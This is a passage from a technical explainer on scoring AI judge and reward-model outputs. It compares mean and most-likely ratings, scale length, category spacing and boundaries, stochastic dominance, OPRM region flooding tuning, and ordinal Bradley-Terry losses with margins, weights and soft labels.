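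When judges rate responses separately, ties account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between using the mean score and using the most likely score. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those. Because a tie counts as half correct, using the mean should raise accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, which tied in 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. In pairs where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

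Ties were also the main reason OPRM lost accuracy when it used the most likely rating instead of the mean rating. Even a perfect judge can't avoid ties on PPE Correctness, because with 32 responses per prompt and only nine possible grades, at least four responses must share a grade.

The other study, by Girrbach and colleagues, gives the mean weaker support. Using the mean improved average accuracy for three judges, including a rise from 0.74 to 0.80 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but lowered it for all three Qwen models tested. The prompts also differed, since judges wrote feedback before giving an ordinary rating but gave only a number when the researchers calculated a mean. The lower accuracy may result more specifically from how Qwen models write the number 10, as discussed below.

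### Nine levels compared with 99

If ties are the main problem, a much longer scale might solve it. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with scores from 1 to 99. They also tested the difference between the two strict win probabilities, which always picks the same winner as the half-credit rule. The table shows accuracy when the models judged without writing an explanation.

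| Judge and benchmark | Most likely score, 9 levels | 99 levels | Mean score, 9 levels | 99 levels | Half-credit rule, 9 levels | 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 78.4 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 72.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.8 |

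Adding ninety levels didn't improve the mean for either judge and changed the accuracy of the half-credit rule by at most 1.2 points. The half-credit probabilities stayed about equally close to the labels, with their mean squared error rising by 0.001 to 0.009 in all four cases.

Accuracy can stay stable while the preferences for individual pairs change. Changing the scale reversed the preference inferred with the half-credit rule in about 8% of GPT-4o's RewardBench pairs and 14% of its MT-Bench pairs. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were about 4% and 5%. A developer who needs the right answer for a particular pair should therefore be cautious about a preference that appears on only one scale.

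Increasing the scale from nine levels to 99 improved accuracy when the researchers rounded the mean of each score distribution to a whole number. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, ties fell from 16% of pairs to 3%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 26% to 7%, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.5%. Rounding discards the fractions that distinguish similar responses, and a 99-level scale preserves some of those differences.

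The most likely score didn't benefit in the same way. GPT-4o's ties increased from 17% to 20%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 35% to 24%. A preference for round numbers is probably one reason. When GPT-4o rated MT-Bench responses from 1 to 99 after an explanation, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, but only 0.002 to each number next to a multiple of 5. The 19 multiples of 5 therefore received about 68% of the probability, and GPT-4o hardly used most of the other 80 numbers.

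Written explanations change the result somewhat. When the judge wrote one, moving to 99 levels raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean by 3.2 points on RewardBench and 0.6 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's accuracy was unchanged on RewardBench and rose by 1.2 points on MT-Bench. A judge that writes an explanation tends to commit to a verdict before it gives a score. On the nine-point scale, explanations reduced the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from about 0.8 of a grade to 0.3. When nearly all the probability is on one grade, the mean is close to a whole number, so finer grades can add more information.

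### Why the most likely score is sensitive to the scale

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against using the most likely score. If a judge has a continuous distribution of scores in mind and the rating scale divides it into categories, replacing each score with the centre of its category moves that score by at most half a category. The mean and every percentile, including the median, therefore also move by at most half a category. The most likely score has no such limit, because the most likely category is the one with the largest total area under the distribution, and it may be far from the distribution's peak.

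The same problem appears when a developer merges discrete grades. Suppose a judge uses a ten-point scale and gives an output these probabilities:

| Rating | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The most likely rating is 9. Merging neighbouring grades into five pairs gives probabilities of 0.5 for 5–6, 0.2 for 7–8 and 0.3 for 9–10. The most likely category is now 5–6, even though the judge's opinion is the same. If each pair is scored at its midpoint, the mean changes only from 6.95 to 7.1.

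This instability occurs only when a distribution has more than one peak, as it often does on long scales. The researchers measured how much probability they would have to add to a distribution to give it a single peak, as a share of the new total. For GPT-4o on RewardBench without explanations, the average was 0.008 with nine levels and 0.409 with 99, largely because the model tends to choose round numbers.

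An experiment tested the theory by measuring how often each method's verdict changed between the two scales. The measure is 0 if every verdict stays the same and 1 if every verdict is reversed, and it also counts changes to and from ties. Without explanations, taking the most likely score was the most sensitive method in all four tests, with values from 0.150 to 0.247, compared with 0.042 to 0.136 for the mean. With explanations, it was about as sensitive as the rounded mean and the median, and slightly less sensitive for GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The theory therefore predicts the results well only when the judge's score distribution is wide.

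### Scores of 10 and above

Long scales can also make the rating distribution harder to read. Wang and colleagues could read scores up to 99 from a single token because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 encode each two-digit number as one token. But OpenAI's interface reports only the 20 most likely tokens. When GPT-4o rated on 99 levels without giving an explanation, the scores among those tokens covered only about 88% of its probability on RewardBench and 90% on MT-Bench.

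OPRM's scale stops at 9 because Qwen's tokeniser splits larger numbers into single digits. A scale from 1 to 99 would require the probabilities of the nine possible first digits and, for each, the probability that a second digit follows. That takes ten next-token predictions instead of one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls this computation prohibitive. That seems too strong for scoring, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for the nine short continuations. The extra predictions matter more in training, which repeats them for both outputs in every pair.

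Reading only the first token of a rating takes less compute but can give badly wrong results. Suppose a judge gives an excellent output a 10 with probability 0.5, a 9 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.2. Its mean rating is 9.3. If the model writes 10 as "1" followed by "0", the first token is "1" with probability 0.5. A program that counts this as a rating of 1 calculates a mean of 4.8 and would rank the output below one that always gets a 5.

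This error could explain the poor results for Qwen in the study by Girrbach and colleagues, who calculated means from next-token probabilities on a scale that went up to 10. Accuracy was 0.64 for Qwen3 14B and 0.57 for Qwen3 32B, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 when the same models gave ordinary ten-point ratings. On some benchmarks, Qwen's mean scores correlated slightly negatively with the reference ratings, as one would expect if the best responses often counted as a 1. Phi-4, Llama 3.3 and a judge built on Llama, whose tokenisers store 10 as one token, did well. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen's results to poorly calibrated probabilities and don't test the tokeniser explanation. Repeating the experiment with a scale from 1 to 9 would show which explanation is right.

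## How spacing and category boundaries change the inferred preference

Two scales with the same number of categories can lead to different preferences if their categories are spaced differently. "Spacing" can refer to the numbers a developer assigns to the categories after the judges have chosen their grades. Changing those numbers changes the average but not the win probability. Spacing can also refer to where the boundaries between categories fall on the underlying range of quality, which depends on how the rubric describes each grade and how judges read it. Moving a boundary changes the grades judges give, so it can change both the average and the win probability.

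### Renumbering the categories

Suppose output C always gets a 3 on a five-point scale, while output D gets a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. C has the higher rating 60% of the time, but D's average is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 5 = 3.2$, above C's average of 3. A developer who compares win probabilities would choose C, and one who compares averages would choose D.

Now suppose the developer decides that the top two grades are close in quality and renumbers the 5 as 4.2. D's average falls to 2.88, so C is now ahead on both measures. C's win probability is still 0.6, because 4.2 is still greater than 3. Any renumbering that keeps the grades in order preserves every win, loss and tie, because if $v_k$ is the number attached to grade $k$, then $v_j > v_k$ exactly when $j > k$.

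Rank tests such as Mann and Whitney's also depend only on the order of the values. *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance* (2022) illustrates this with income data from 1978 and 1986. Squaring every income, or taking its square root, left the p-values of the rank-based tests unchanged. A competing test depends on the distances between incomes, and squaring after-tax incomes changed one of its results from a rejection at the 5% level to a non-rejection.

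The drawback of this invariance is that a win probability ignores the size of each win. If the judges who gave D a 5 found it far more useful than C, and the others found it only slightly worse, D may be the better output overall. An average rating can reflect this, but only if the distances between the numbers match the differences in usefulness.

### When no renumbering can reverse the averages

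An average can be built up one step at a time. Every output starts with the value of the lowest grade, $v_1$, and gains the step from $v_{k-1}$ to $v_k$ whenever its rating is $k$ or higher. The difference between the average values of two outputs is therefore

$$\bar v_A - \bar v_B = \sum_{k=2}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,\big[P(R_A \ge k) - P(R_B \ge k)\big]$$

For C and D, the steps are:

| Step | Size, evenly spaced | Size, top grade at 4.2 | Probability that C gains it | Probability that D gains it |
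|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

C is more likely to be rated at least 3, while D is more likely to be rated at least 4 and to be rated 5, so which has the higher average depends on the spacing between grades. D is ahead only if the distance from 3 to 5 is more than 1.5 times the distance from 2 to 3. With even spacing it is twice as large, so D is ahead. If the top grade is placed at 4.2 instead of 5, it is only 1.2 times as large, and C is ahead.

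If one output is at least as likely as the other to reach each rating level, all the terms in the sum have the same sign and no renumbering can reverse the averages. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is also necessary, because if even one term has the opposite sign, a developer can reverse the averages by making the corresponding step between ratings large enough. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives a general version that also covers continuous scores, in which one variable dominates another if and only if its average is at least as high under every bounded function that never decreases.

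In the five-point example from earlier sections, A dominates B because its chances of reaching grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, while B's are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A therefore has the higher average under any set of numbers that increase with the grade, although the size of its lead depends on the numbers chosen. Dominance also guarantees that A wins at least as often as it loses when the ratings are independent, so averages and win probabilities agree on the direction. Winning more often doesn't imply dominance, since C usually beats D without dominating it.

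### Evidence from research on happiness

Economists have argued about this problem for years, because surveys ask people to rate their happiness in a few ordered categories and researchers then average the answers. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, show that renumbering the categories can change empirical results. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed to rank groups by average happiness without assuming a particular distribution.

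Bond and Lang point out that even assuming a standard model, such as normally distributed happiness, doesn't determine which group has the higher average unless the variances are exactly equal. If the variances differ, the two normal cumulative distributions always cross, so neither dominates. Suppose A's underlying scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and B's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the developer replaces every score $s$ with $e^s$, which keeps the scores in order, B's average becomes higher than A's (3.08 versus 2.72). The probability that A scores higher stays at 0.609.

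Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal may be possible but still implausible. One of their examples uses American survey data in which people called themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As the logarithm of income per head rose by one unit, the share of "very happy" people fell by 5.4 percentage points and the share of "not too happy" people fell by 2.5. With the categories numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It rises only if the gap between the lower two categories is more than 2.11 times the gap between the upper two. Even when the researchers gave the top two categories the same number, the rise was not statistically significant.

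They argue more broadly that people use rating scales in a roughly linear way, although less so when there are only three options. In German survey data, reversals were impossible or required implausible spacing for almost all the variables they studied. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the assumption of linearity more broadly by running new experiments and replicating over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers. They found that people's use of scales was only mildly nonlinear. They also found that the signs and statistical significance of the estimates mostly held under plausible changes in spacing, but their relative sizes did not.

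If ratings of model outputs behave like happiness ratings, a developer can usually trust an average to show which output is better, but should be more careful about using it to judge how much better. The comparison is imperfect because happiness surveys ask people to report a feeling, while grading rubrics often describe each level in words. AI judges may also use numbers less evenly than people do. For instance, GPT-4o strongly prefers multiples of 5 on a 99-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with linear use of the scale.

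A developer can check how much a result depends on spacing. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) proposes a method that tests estimates against a range of plausible renumberings. For a pair of outputs, the developer can use the formula above. If all the differences in brackets have the same sign, changing the spacing cannot reverse the preference. Otherwise, the developer can calculate the spacing at which the averages become equal and judge whether it is plausible. For C and D, the averages are equal when the top grade is worth 4.5, which is close enough to 5 that D's lead deserves little trust.

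### The spacing inside a win probability

A win probability needs no numbers from the developer, but it still gives some differences between grades more weight than others. To see this, give each grade a value equal to its half-credit probability against B. With B's rating distribution of (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), the five grades are worth 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A's average value is

$$0.1(0.2) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.4(0.8) + 0.2(0.95) = 0.68$$

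which is A's half-credit probability against B. The half-credit rule is therefore also an average, but B's ratings determine the spacing. The steps on either side of 3 are twice as large as the outer ones because B gets a 3 so often.

This spacing changes with the opponent, so beating one output doesn't guarantee doing well against another. C's half-credit probability against B is 0.5, and D's is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.5$. They do equally well against B even though C beats D 60% of the time. A developer who wants one score per output without choosing numbers for the categories could use each output's half-credit probability against a fixed pool of other outputs, but the scores would depend on the pool.

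OPRM is trained only on the order of the ratings, but it scores each output by its average rating, which depends on the spacing between ratings. If it predicted the distributions of C and D, its training formula would give C a 0.6 chance of beating D, but its reward scores would rank D above C. A pair that the model fits fairly well in training can therefore count as an error in an accuracy test.

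### Using averages as Bradley-Terry scores

When a developer puts average ratings into the Bradley-Terry formula, the length of the scale affects the preference probability. A and B average 3.7 and 3.0 on the five-point scale, so the gap is 0.7 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.668. Stretching the same grades evenly over a scale from 1 to 9 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.802.

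| Numbers attached to the five grades | A's average | B's average | Gap | Bradley-Terry probability | Half-credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.544 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.68 |
| 1 to 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 100 | 67.5 | 50 | 17.5 | More than 0.9999999 | 0.68 |

The judgements are identical in every row. The close match between 0.668 and 0.68 on the 1-to-5 scale is a coincidence of that scale's length.

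A developer can correct for the length of the scale by multiplying the gap by a constant before applying the logistic function, and choosing the constant that best predicts real choices. If judges chose A 68% of the time, the constant would be about 1.08 on the scale from 1 to 5 and 0.54 on the scale from 1 to 9. But a single positive constant can't correct uneven spacing, and it can't fix the prediction for C and D, because D would still have the higher predicted probability of being chosen.

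Researchers often average ratings of generated text without considering these assumptions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales. In 31 of them, the researchers treated the points as evenly spaced, and only one paper justified doing so. Converting each annotator's ratings to standard deviations from their own average doesn't correct uneven spacing, since it shifts and stretches the whole scale without changing the relative size of its steps.

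### Moving the boundaries between categories

A developer can undo a renumbering by going back to the original grades, but can't fix a badly placed category boundary that way, because the judge reports only the category and not the finer impression behind it.

The two normal scores used earlier have means of 0.5 for A and 0 for B and standard deviations of 1, which gives an underlying probability of 0.638 that A is preferred to B. If judges report only whether an output passes or fails, the inferred preference changes as the boundary between the two grades moves, as the table shows.

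| Boundary | A passes | B passes | Tie mass | Strict win probability | Half-credit rule | Untied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.933 | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.148 | 0.546 | 0.725 |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.358 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.631 | 0.260 | 0.575 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.913 | 0.065 | 0.522 | 0.755 |

With two categories, the half-credit probability is one half plus half the difference between the pass rates. That difference is largest when the cutoff is 0.25, halfway between the two means, which gives a half-credit probability of 0.599. With a cutoff of 2, nearly all outputs fail and the half-credit probability drops to 0.522. But A's share of the untied comparisons rises from 0.690 to 0.755, because A accounts for a larger share of the outputs that pass the higher cutoff.

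Two outputs can therefore look nearly equal just because the rubric sets a standard that both usually fail or both usually meet. The best boundary for one pair may be useless for another. For example, "contains no factual errors" may separate the answers of two weak models well but not those of two strong models, which pass almost every time. Several boundaries spread over the range of quality reduce this risk, which is another reason to use more than two categories.

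Moving a boundary can also reverse a preference. Suppose judges graded C and D only as pass or fail. With the boundary between 2 and 3, C would always pass, D would pass 40% of the time, and C's half-credit probability would be 0.8. With the boundary between 3 and 4, C would always fail, D would still pass 40% of the time, and C's half-credit probability would be 0.3. Stochastic dominance rules out this reversal too. The probability of reaching grade $k$ is the pass rate when the boundary lies just below $k$, so a dominant output has at least as high a pass rate wherever the boundary falls.

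Averaging ratings can put two systems in the wrong order even when the category boundaries are equally spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider an annotator whose sense of quality runs from 0 to 5 and who rounds it up to the next whole number. They prove that averaging the rounded ratings reverses the true order if the rounding favours the worse system by more than its real disadvantage. Suppose one output always has a quality of 2.9 and gets a 3. Another has a quality of 2.1 or 3.1 with equal probability and gets a 3 or a 4. Its average quality is lower, at 2.6, but its average rating is higher, at 3.5. The half-credit rule also favours the second output, giving it a 0.75 chance of winning when the underlying chance is 0.5.

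Rounding up adds less than one point to any rating, so it can reverse only differences smaller than one point. Differences between a new system and the best existing one are often that small, which is why Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales.

"The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation" compares two ways of evaluating stories by human writers and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. One averages five-point ratings, and the other asks annotators to estimate how likely they are to prefer one system's stories to another's. Earlier research suggested five results that a good method should reproduce. The averages reproduced two, and the probability estimates reproduced all five. This is good evidence that the usual method of averaging ratings can fail, but weaker evidence about the effect of spacing, because the two methods also asked annotators different questions.

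### Tying ratings to levels of quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces region flooding tuning to give OPRM's ratings a firmer meaning. The method adds a quality label to each output. The labels match the three rating ranges in OPRM's prompt: 1 to 3 for "bad", 4 to 6 for "normal" and 7 to 9 for "good".

The paper starts with a simpler version called region tuning. It keeps the strict win probability but counts only those wins in which both ratings fall in the labelled regions. If the chosen output is good and the rejected one is bad, nine combinations count, with the chosen output at 7, 8 or 9 and the rejected one at 1, 2 or 3. The chosen output wins in all nine, so the sum is a simple product:

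$$J = P(R_c \ge 7)\; P(R_r \le 3)$$

The loss, $-\log J$, then splits into one term for each output:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(R_c \ge 7) - \log P(R_r \le 3)$$

Each term is an ordinary classification loss that depends on only one output, so the loss no longer compares the two outputs. Moving some of the chosen output's probability from 7 to 9 leaves $J$ unchanged because the region's total stays the same. This is the flat gradient that the paper describes. The model learns to put each output in the right region, but the loss does not push the two apart within those regions.

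Flooding restores that incentive by adding neighbouring combinations until the square of nine becomes a triangle. For example, one such triangle includes every combination in which the chosen output's rating is at least four grades higher. A chosen rating of 7 is then paired with rejected ratings up to 3, an 8 with ratings up to 4 and a 9 with ratings up to 5. Suppose the rejected output gets 1 to 3 with probability 0.7, 4 with probability 0.2 and 5 with probability 0.1. The reward for extra probability on a chosen rating of 7, 8 or 9 is 0.7 in each case under the square, but 0.7, 0.9 and 1 respectively under this triangle.

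The triangle also makes the labels less strict, since a chosen output labelled good gets some credit for a score of 6 if the rejected one scores 1 or 2. The extra incentive fades as training succeeds, because once the rejected output always scores 3 or less, an 8 or a 9 earns no more than a 7.

Pairs with the same label don't have the flat gradient. Two good outputs have only three winning combinations (8 over 7, 9 over 7 and 9 over 8), which already form a triangle. But restricting both outputs to three grades increases the strict rule's penalty for ties. Two outputs with identical distributions over those grades have a strict win probability of at most 1/3, compared with 0.444 over all nine grades.

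Removing flooding lowered accuracy on PPE Correctness by 1.0% to 2.9%. The researchers also trained two plain classifiers on the same data to see whether the labels alone could explain the method's performance. One picked the most likely of the three levels and averaged 54.3 over the four benchmarks. The other gave the levels the values 2, 5 and 8, took their probability-weighted average, and reached 70.6. OPRM with region flooding tuning averaged 73.9. Ties probably explain most of the gap between the two classifiers, since three levels can't separate many outputs. The 3.3-point gap between the better classifier and OPRM suggests that the model learns something from comparing outputs that it doesn't learn from the labels alone.

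### Mixed benchmark results and better calibration

Basic OPRM, trained without quality labels, averaged 74.2 at this size, slightly more than the tuned version's 73.9. The effect of tuning varied with the benchmark and model size. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −1.6 | +1.2 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
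| 14B | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| 32B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 72B | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Scores on both PPE benchmarks rose at every model size, RewardBench scores fell at every size, and RMB scores rose only for the largest model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the uneven results to noisy labels. For general data, GPT-4o scored each output on several criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores and divided the averages into three levels. They then checked answers to mathematics and coding problems and marked the wrong ones as bad, but they couldn't check subjective answers this way.

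That explanation fits the gains on PPE Correctness, which consists of tasks with checkable answers, but it fits the losses on RewardBench poorly. Most of the RewardBench decline came from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, where the labels should have been most reliable. The 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy fell from 96.7 to 88.4, while its accuracy on the mathematics problems in PPE Correctness rose from 73.2 to 76.8. The paper notes that RewardBench has known problems with data contamination, so test examples may have appeared in training data. Without RewardBench, the average improved at all four model sizes, by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

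The labelling procedure also reintroduces both kinds of spacing. Averaging GPT-4o's scores treats them as evenly spaced, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between bad, normal and good. A different cut-off would change which outputs the model learns to rate from 7 to 9.

Careful human labels gave more consistent results. Six experts labelled role-playing dialogues, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two agreed. Tuning with these labels improved all four measures, whether or not the training data also included general preference pairs without quality labels. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 64.3 to 65.4 without those pairs and from 68.1 to 70.2 with them.

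Tuning also improved calibration. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.62% to 5.18% and raised accuracy in the same test from 81.04% to 90.90%. But the test groups ratings into the bad, normal and good levels that the tuned model trained on, and basic OPRM never saw those labels. The result therefore shows that the tuned model learned the levels well, but doesn't establish that its preference probabilities are more accurate.

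In another experiment, experts selected 100 outputs as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad. Basic OPRM generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and the tuned model moved these scores towards 7–9 and 1–3, respectively. A developer could therefore set a minimum acceptable score more easily with the tuned model, at least for clear cases.

### How much the boundary test shows

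To check whether the choice of regions matters, the researchers trained another 32-billion-parameter model on a scale from 0 to 9, with 0–3 as bad, 4–5 as normal and 6–9 as good.

| Regions | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| 0–3, 4–5, 6–9 | 89.1 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 73.8 |

The averages differ by only 0.1, partly because gains on two benchmarks offset losses on the other two. Even so, no single benchmark differs by more than 0.5 points. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* concludes that the method is highly robust to the choice of regions.

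The experiment supports a narrower claim because it tests one alternative at one model size. It also changes the number of grades and the regions at the same time, so their effects could cancel out. The alternative is fairly mild too, since it keeps the order of the levels and gives each at least two grades.

More importantly, the test changes which digits represent each level, but not which outputs count as good. A dialogue or proof labelled "normal" in the original training data would presumably keep that label in the new version, with fewer digits available for it. In the pass-or-fail example, by contrast, moving the boundary from 0.25 to 2 changed the grades of many outputs. To test that kind of change, the researchers would have to keep the nine digits and move the cut-offs that turn GPT-4o's average scores into labels.

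The benchmarks also count only correct choices, so they can't show whether the preference probabilities are robust to the choice of regions.

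## Graded comparisons and the thresholds between them

The spacing problem takes a new form in graded comparisons, where each category describes a pair of outputs but each output still has its own continuous reward score. A developer has to decide how much larger the score difference should be for "much better" than for "slightly better". Some methods use differences set by hand, and others learn them from the data.

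Below, $d$ is the score of output A minus the score of output B. When an annotator prefers A, the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, regardless of how strong the preference is.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways in which developers have added strength to this loss. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference when they trained the reward models for Llama 2:

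$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2-Preference project instead multiplied the loss by a weight $w$ of 3, 2 or 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma(d)$$

Researchers at Apple used soft labels, which replace the annotator's choice with a probability $p$ that A is better:

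$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

A typical set of soft labels is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

The three losses have different effects on the same pair. Suppose the current difference $d$ is 0.7 and the annotator prefers A. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes $d$ upwards, measured by how fast the loss falls as $d$ rises. Plain Bradley-Terry gives 0.332 for every strength of preference.

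| Judgement of A | Push with margin | Push with weight | Push with soft label | Difference at which the soft-label push is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.909 | 0.995 | 0.282 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.786 | 0.664 | 0.182 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.574 | 0.332 | 0.082 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.332 | not used | −0.018 | 0.62 |

The loss for a soft label $p$ is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, so each label sets a target difference of $d = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, shown in the last column. The targets are unevenly spaced even though the labels are evenly spaced. The step from "negligibly" to "slightly" better adds 0.48 to the target difference, and the step from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21. A developer who picks round probabilities like these has therefore chosen an uneven spacing for the scores, perhaps without noticing.

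Margins and weights set no upper limit on the difference between the two reward scores. If the difference is already 4, a "slightly better" judgement still increases it a little under either method, while a soft label of 0.75 for the same judgement reduces it.

When annotators disagree about a pair, margins and weights can also change the learned preference probability. Suppose that 66.8% of annotators call A slightly better and the rest call B slightly better. Plain Bradley-Terry learns a score difference of 0.70. A margin of 1 raises this to about 1.21, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a preference probability of 0.77, higher than the actual 66.8%. Weights have no effect here because every annotator reports the same strength. They do have an effect if 60% of annotators call B slightly better and 40% call A significantly better. With weights of 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "significantly",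 the votes total 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the model gives A a two-thirds chance of being preferred, although most annotators chose B. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but the result is no longer the probability that an annotator prefers A.

### Strength as a share of the population

Soft labels have a possible justification in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Its central assumption is a condition called marginal unbiasedness. Give each category a value $Z$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for "A is better", 0 for "B is better" and 0.5 for a tie. The condition requires the average value over annotators to equal the Bradley-Terry probability:

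$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, A, B] = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

With only the values 0 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With more values, each category has a meaning that a developer can write into the annotation guidelines. If "slightly better" has the value 0.75, an annotator should choose it when about 75% of the population would agree that A is better. The "wisdom of the crowd" in the paper's subtitle is the idea that individual annotators can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out on average.

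The paper proves that finer feedback helps under this condition. The proof uses the fact that a weighted coin flip can turn any finer label into a binary one. If an annotator reports 0.75, the coin lands on A 75% of the time. The binary label has the same average as the original, but the flip adds noise. Because the soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, the loss for the finer label equals the average loss over all possible flips. Training on finer labels therefore aims at the same scores with less noise. The formal version shows that finer feedback lowers the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

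The pair with a difference of 0.7 shows how large this benefit could be. The Bradley-Terry probability is 0.668, so binary labels have a variance of $0.668 \times 0.332 = 0.222$. Suppose instead that annotators have five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and always choose one of the two nearest to 0.668, reporting 0.75 about 67% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The average is still 0.668, but the variance is only 0.014, so one five-level label is as informative as about 16 binary ones. With three levels, the variance is 0.056 and one label is as informative as about four binary ones.

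In the paper's experiments, the researchers used preference probabilities from an existing reward model to simulate labels in four forms: binary, three-level, five-level and the exact probability. Finer labels produced better reward models, both on data similar to the training set and on data from other sources. Adding a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. But the simulation generated labels with the correct average, which guaranteed that the theory's condition held. The results therefore support the theory's prediction for unbiased annotators, but they don't show whether real annotators are unbiased.

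There is reason to doubt it, because annotators would have to report how the population is divided instead of what they think themselves. In the five-level example, no annotator ever says that B is better, even though a third of them would choose B on a binary scale. If annotators report their own opinions and each finds the preference slight, 66.8% of labels are 0.75 and 33.2% are 0.25. The average label is then 0.584, and the model learns a difference of 0.34 instead of 0.70. The disagreement enters the loss twice, once through the split between annotators and once through the soft label.

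A single soft label also can't distinguish mild agreement from strong disagreement. The same label could mean that everyone finds A slightly better, or that three quarters of annotators find it much better and the rest find it much worse. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that standard reward models, including Bradley-Terry ones, fail to account for disagreement between annotators. Writing "75% of people would agree" into the guidelines may reduce the double counting, but it asks annotators to predict other people's opinions. A developer could test the condition by giving random groups of annotators different scales for the same pairs and comparing the averages.

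### Thresholds on the score difference

Afsharrad and colleagues instead assume that an annotator perceives the score difference $d$ with some random error and reports the category that the perceived difference falls into. Thresholds separate the categories, so the labels don't need numerical values. If the error follows a logistic distribution, this is the ordered logit model, a standard method for ordered categories.

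A scale with seven categories needs six thresholds, $\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, with "about equal" between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$. The probability that the perceived difference falls below any threshold $\zeta$ is $\sigma(\zeta - d)$, so a category between a lower threshold $a$ and an upper threshold $b$ has probability

$$P(a < \text{perceived difference} < b) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

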